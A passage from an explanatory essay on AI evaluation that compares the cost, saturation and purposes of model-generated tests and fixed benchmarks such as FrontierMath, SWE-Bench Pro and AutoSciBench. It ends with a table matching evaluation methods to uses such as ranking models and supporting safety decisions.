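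The comparison changes once it includes the cost of checking the generated questions. If an expert charges $100 an hour and needs 15 minutes per question, checking 50 questions costs $1,250, about 400 times as much as writing them. The generated test is still far cheaper for one model. But if every model gets a new test, the total passes $50,000 at the 40th model, while the expert-written questions can be reused for free. If each check takes three hours, which is plausible for advanced mathematics, the total passes $50,000 at the fourth model.

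This calculation favours the fixed benchmark in one respect, because it assumes the expert questions stay useful without repairs. OpenAI's experience with SWE-bench Verified suggests they don't. Building that benchmark took about 5,100 expert reviews (three for each of 1,699 candidate tasks), and the later audit took at least 828 more.

Model auditors can lower the cost of checking both generated tests and fixed benchmarks. The five-model audit of 50 BIXBench tasks cost $14.38, so a developer could audit every generated set this way and have experts review only the flagged tasks. Errors that all the models miss would still remain, and the auditors may miss the same errors as the evaluator.

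For very hard tasks, running the test can cost more than either writing or checking it. *FrontierMath Erdős* allows each model up to $300 per problem, or $20,400 for all 68.

### Saturation

FrontierMath Tier 4 was meant to remain difficult for a long time. The best score rose from about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 to 97.6% some 14 months later, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the later score as 98%. Both 97.6% and 98% are consistent with 40 correct answers out of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. GPT-6 Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

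Most of the rise in scores on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* came late. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13%. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in January 2026 (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*), and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%.

All of those scores are from the first version of the benchmark, so some of the final jump may come from the corrections. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private problems. If it had failed all seven of the problems that Epoch AI later removed, and all 12 of the corrected ones had wrongly counted against it, its score on the new version would be 30 out of 41, or 73%. GPT-6 Astra scored 24 points above even this upper bound, so the newer model is much stronger on these problems.

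Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The best argument for generated tests is that fixed benchmarks can become outdated this quickly, and an evaluator model can write a replacement in hours. But the replacement also has to be harder, which is difficult once the model being tested is as capable as the evaluator. GPT-6 Astra averaged 94% on the scientific tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for *AutoSciBench*, which shows how quickly an evaluator can fall behind the models it tests.

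An evaluator can always make a task longer, for example by asking for ten calculations instead of one. This lowers scores, but it tests sustained accuracy more than any new ability. A better option is to give the evaluator one of the advantages described earlier, such as documents that the target hasn't seen.

Formal mathematics may be the most promising case. Lean can check a proof that neither the evaluator nor any person could have written, so an evaluator could propose conjectures without knowing whether they are true. Choosing them would be the hard part, because a new conjecture might be trivial, extremely deep or impossible to settle, and a target's failure wouldn't show which. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, the mathematician Bloom picked 68 of 652 unsolved problems for their importance and difficulty because, as Epoch AI explains, many Erdős problems had received little attention and eventually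 proved easy.

GPT-6 Astra scored highest in the first official run, solving two problems (3%). But the 17 solutions found by the end of October cover a quarter of the set, so even this benchmark may not stay difficult for long. The official run gives each model only one attempt per problem within the $300 budget, so the score is a poor guide to what models can do with more time and money.

Generated tests can probably remain useful as models improve in fields where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics and parts of programming. For legal advice or essays, a target model that is as capable as the evaluator will also be as capable as the model judging its answers, so the test will depend on people again.

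### Choosing a method for a purpose

A broken task that every model fails does little harm when a test is used to rank models. In a safety decision, however, it could make a dangerous ability look weaker than it is, and a developer might release the model with too few precautions. OpenAI, which uses evaluations in such decisions, warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

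An adaptive search may find an ability that no fixed benchmark covers, but if it finds nothing, that result depends on how capable the evaluator was and how hard it looked. For a safety decision, it makes sense to use both adaptive searches and fixed benchmarks.

| Purpose | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | A private, recently audited fixed benchmark, or a frozen generated test by a model outside the ranking | Every model gets the same questions under the same conditions |
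| Tracking progress over years | A series of fixed versions with linking questions, and old models retested on new versions | Each version saturates, and the links separate stronger models from easier questions |
| Finding unknown failures | Adaptive evaluation, followed by new questions to confirm each pattern | A fixed set contains only what its makers thought to include |
| Checking one deployment | A generated test based on the user's own private documents, with a sample checked by people who do the work | Public benchmarks may not cover the task, and comparison with other models matters less |
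| Supporting a safety decision | A private fixed test with a pass mark set in advance, plus an adaptive search with strong elicitation | Nobody can move the pass mark after seeing the score, and the search may reveal an ability that the fixed test missed |
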